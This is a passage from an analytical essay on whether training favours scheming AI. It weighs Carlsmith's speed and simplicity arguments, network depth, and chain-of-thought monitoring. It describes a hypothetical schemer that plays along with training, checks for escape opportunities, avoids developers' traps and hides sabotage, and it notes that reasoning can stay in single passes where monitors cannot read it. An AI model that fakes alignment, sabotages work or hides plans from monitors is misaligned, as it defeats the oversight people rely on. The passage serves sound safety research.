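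Carlsmith weighs the simpler goal against the extra reasoning needed to decide to play along with training. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps, in which this decision takes at least ten steps, or about 0.1% of the available computation. For the simpler goal to outweigh the extra reasoning, a given percentage of the parameters would have to matter about a thousand times as much to training as the same percentage of the computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect this and concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal.

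The estimated share of the network's steps spent reasoning about training rises if the network has fewer layers. GPT-4 reportedly has about 120 layers. At the same ten steps per layer, it would have 1,200 steps, and ten steps of reasoning about training would take up about 0.8% of them. Ten is also more than the seven or eight steps that language models managed in Xu and colleagues' task, though a step along a branch and a step of reasoning about training may require very different amounts of computation.

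The estimate treats a share of the steps as a share of the computation, which may be wrong. A transformer can work on the task and on the decision to scheme in parallel, using different parts of the same layers. Ten steps might then add no delay and occupy only a few units in each layer. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, as well as the possibility that memory removes the need to decide again on every pass. A fixed-size network also performs the same number of operations whatever its weights, so scheming can't make it slower. Scheming reduces performance only if it displaces calculations that would have improved performance.

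Other parts of scheming could take more computation. A schemer has to keep checking whether it can escape and distinguish real opportunities from traps set by its developers. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught. A schemer could skip the sabotage, but would then be less dangerous before any escape.

Carlsmith concludes that both effects are so small that other influences could swamp them, such as when developers happen to stop training. The simplicity argument also has an odd implication. If training strongly favored the simplest goal, regardless of its connection to the training tasks, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about schemers the goals are more closely connected to training.

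### Whether larger networks favor simplicity over speed

Another argument in the 2024 discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay is that increasing network size weakens the speed constraint. A larger network can run algorithms that need more computation, so training can select the simplest algorithm from a larger set. Supporters point out that larger networks generalize better, and infer that these networks must be closer to a simplicity prior. Carlsmith attributes a similar view to Hubinger, who expects continued scaling to increasingly favor simpler algorithms.

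Part of the evidence is a pattern called double descent. As networks grow, their error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the size where they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Hubinger treats size as a measure of computation, so favoring speed means choosing the smallest network that fits the data. That network is at the peak, where generalization is worst.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that double-descent experiments vary a network's width but not its depth, so the number of sequential steps stays the same. Hubinger concedes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth might do little harm. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's observation that current models don't fit all their training data, which puts them before the double-descent peak. Choosing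 the smallest network that fits the data is also different from training a large network that happens to need few gates.

Making a network larger also relaxes some limits much more than others. Llama 3.1 70B has about 560 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but fewer than seven times as many layers. It can therefore do far more work in parallel and store much longer descriptions, but it gains relatively few sequential steps. Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since training could discover only two more steps in GPT-4o than in a model with 1.6 million parameters.

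It is plausible that larger networks weaken the speed constraint for total computation, but much less plausible for long chains of reasoning in a single pass. We also can't tell from good generalization whether a network favors short programs or just functions that many weight settings compute.

### When the reasoning is written out

Theorems on chain of thought show that a model that writes out its reasoning can again run a short procedure that takes many steps. It still cannot simulate a world, because even a million tokens provide far fewer than the 10¹⁷ steps required.

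Part of the extra computation that scheming requires now takes the form of generated tokens. If a model uses 100 tokens to decide to play along with training and 10,000 on its task, the decision takes up about 1% of the text. Developers can impose a speed penalty of whatever strength they choose by penalizing long answers. Carlsmith lists time pressure, planning in readable text and limits on computation as ways to make scheming harder, but warns that these can make a model less capable. A length penalty could also push short pieces of reasoning back into single passes through the network, where nobody can read them.

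Long plans are harder to hide in this way. Xu and colleagues suggest that strategies with many coordinated steps may have to be taught explicitly or written out, which would make monitoring a model's chain of thought more useful. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found little foresight in models' internal states. From these states, the researchers could usually guess each of the next two tokens within five tries, but they could predict further ahead only on tasks with a regular pattern, such as parity.

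Neither result guarantees that a monitor would see a schemer's plan. Seven or eight hidden steps might be enough for a simple decision, and training on easier cases first can teach a model to take more. A model that has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training doesn't need to write it down. Whether it has a chance to escape depends on the situation, so that answer is harder to store in advance. Checking for such a chance is therefore probably the part of scheming most likely to appear in the text.
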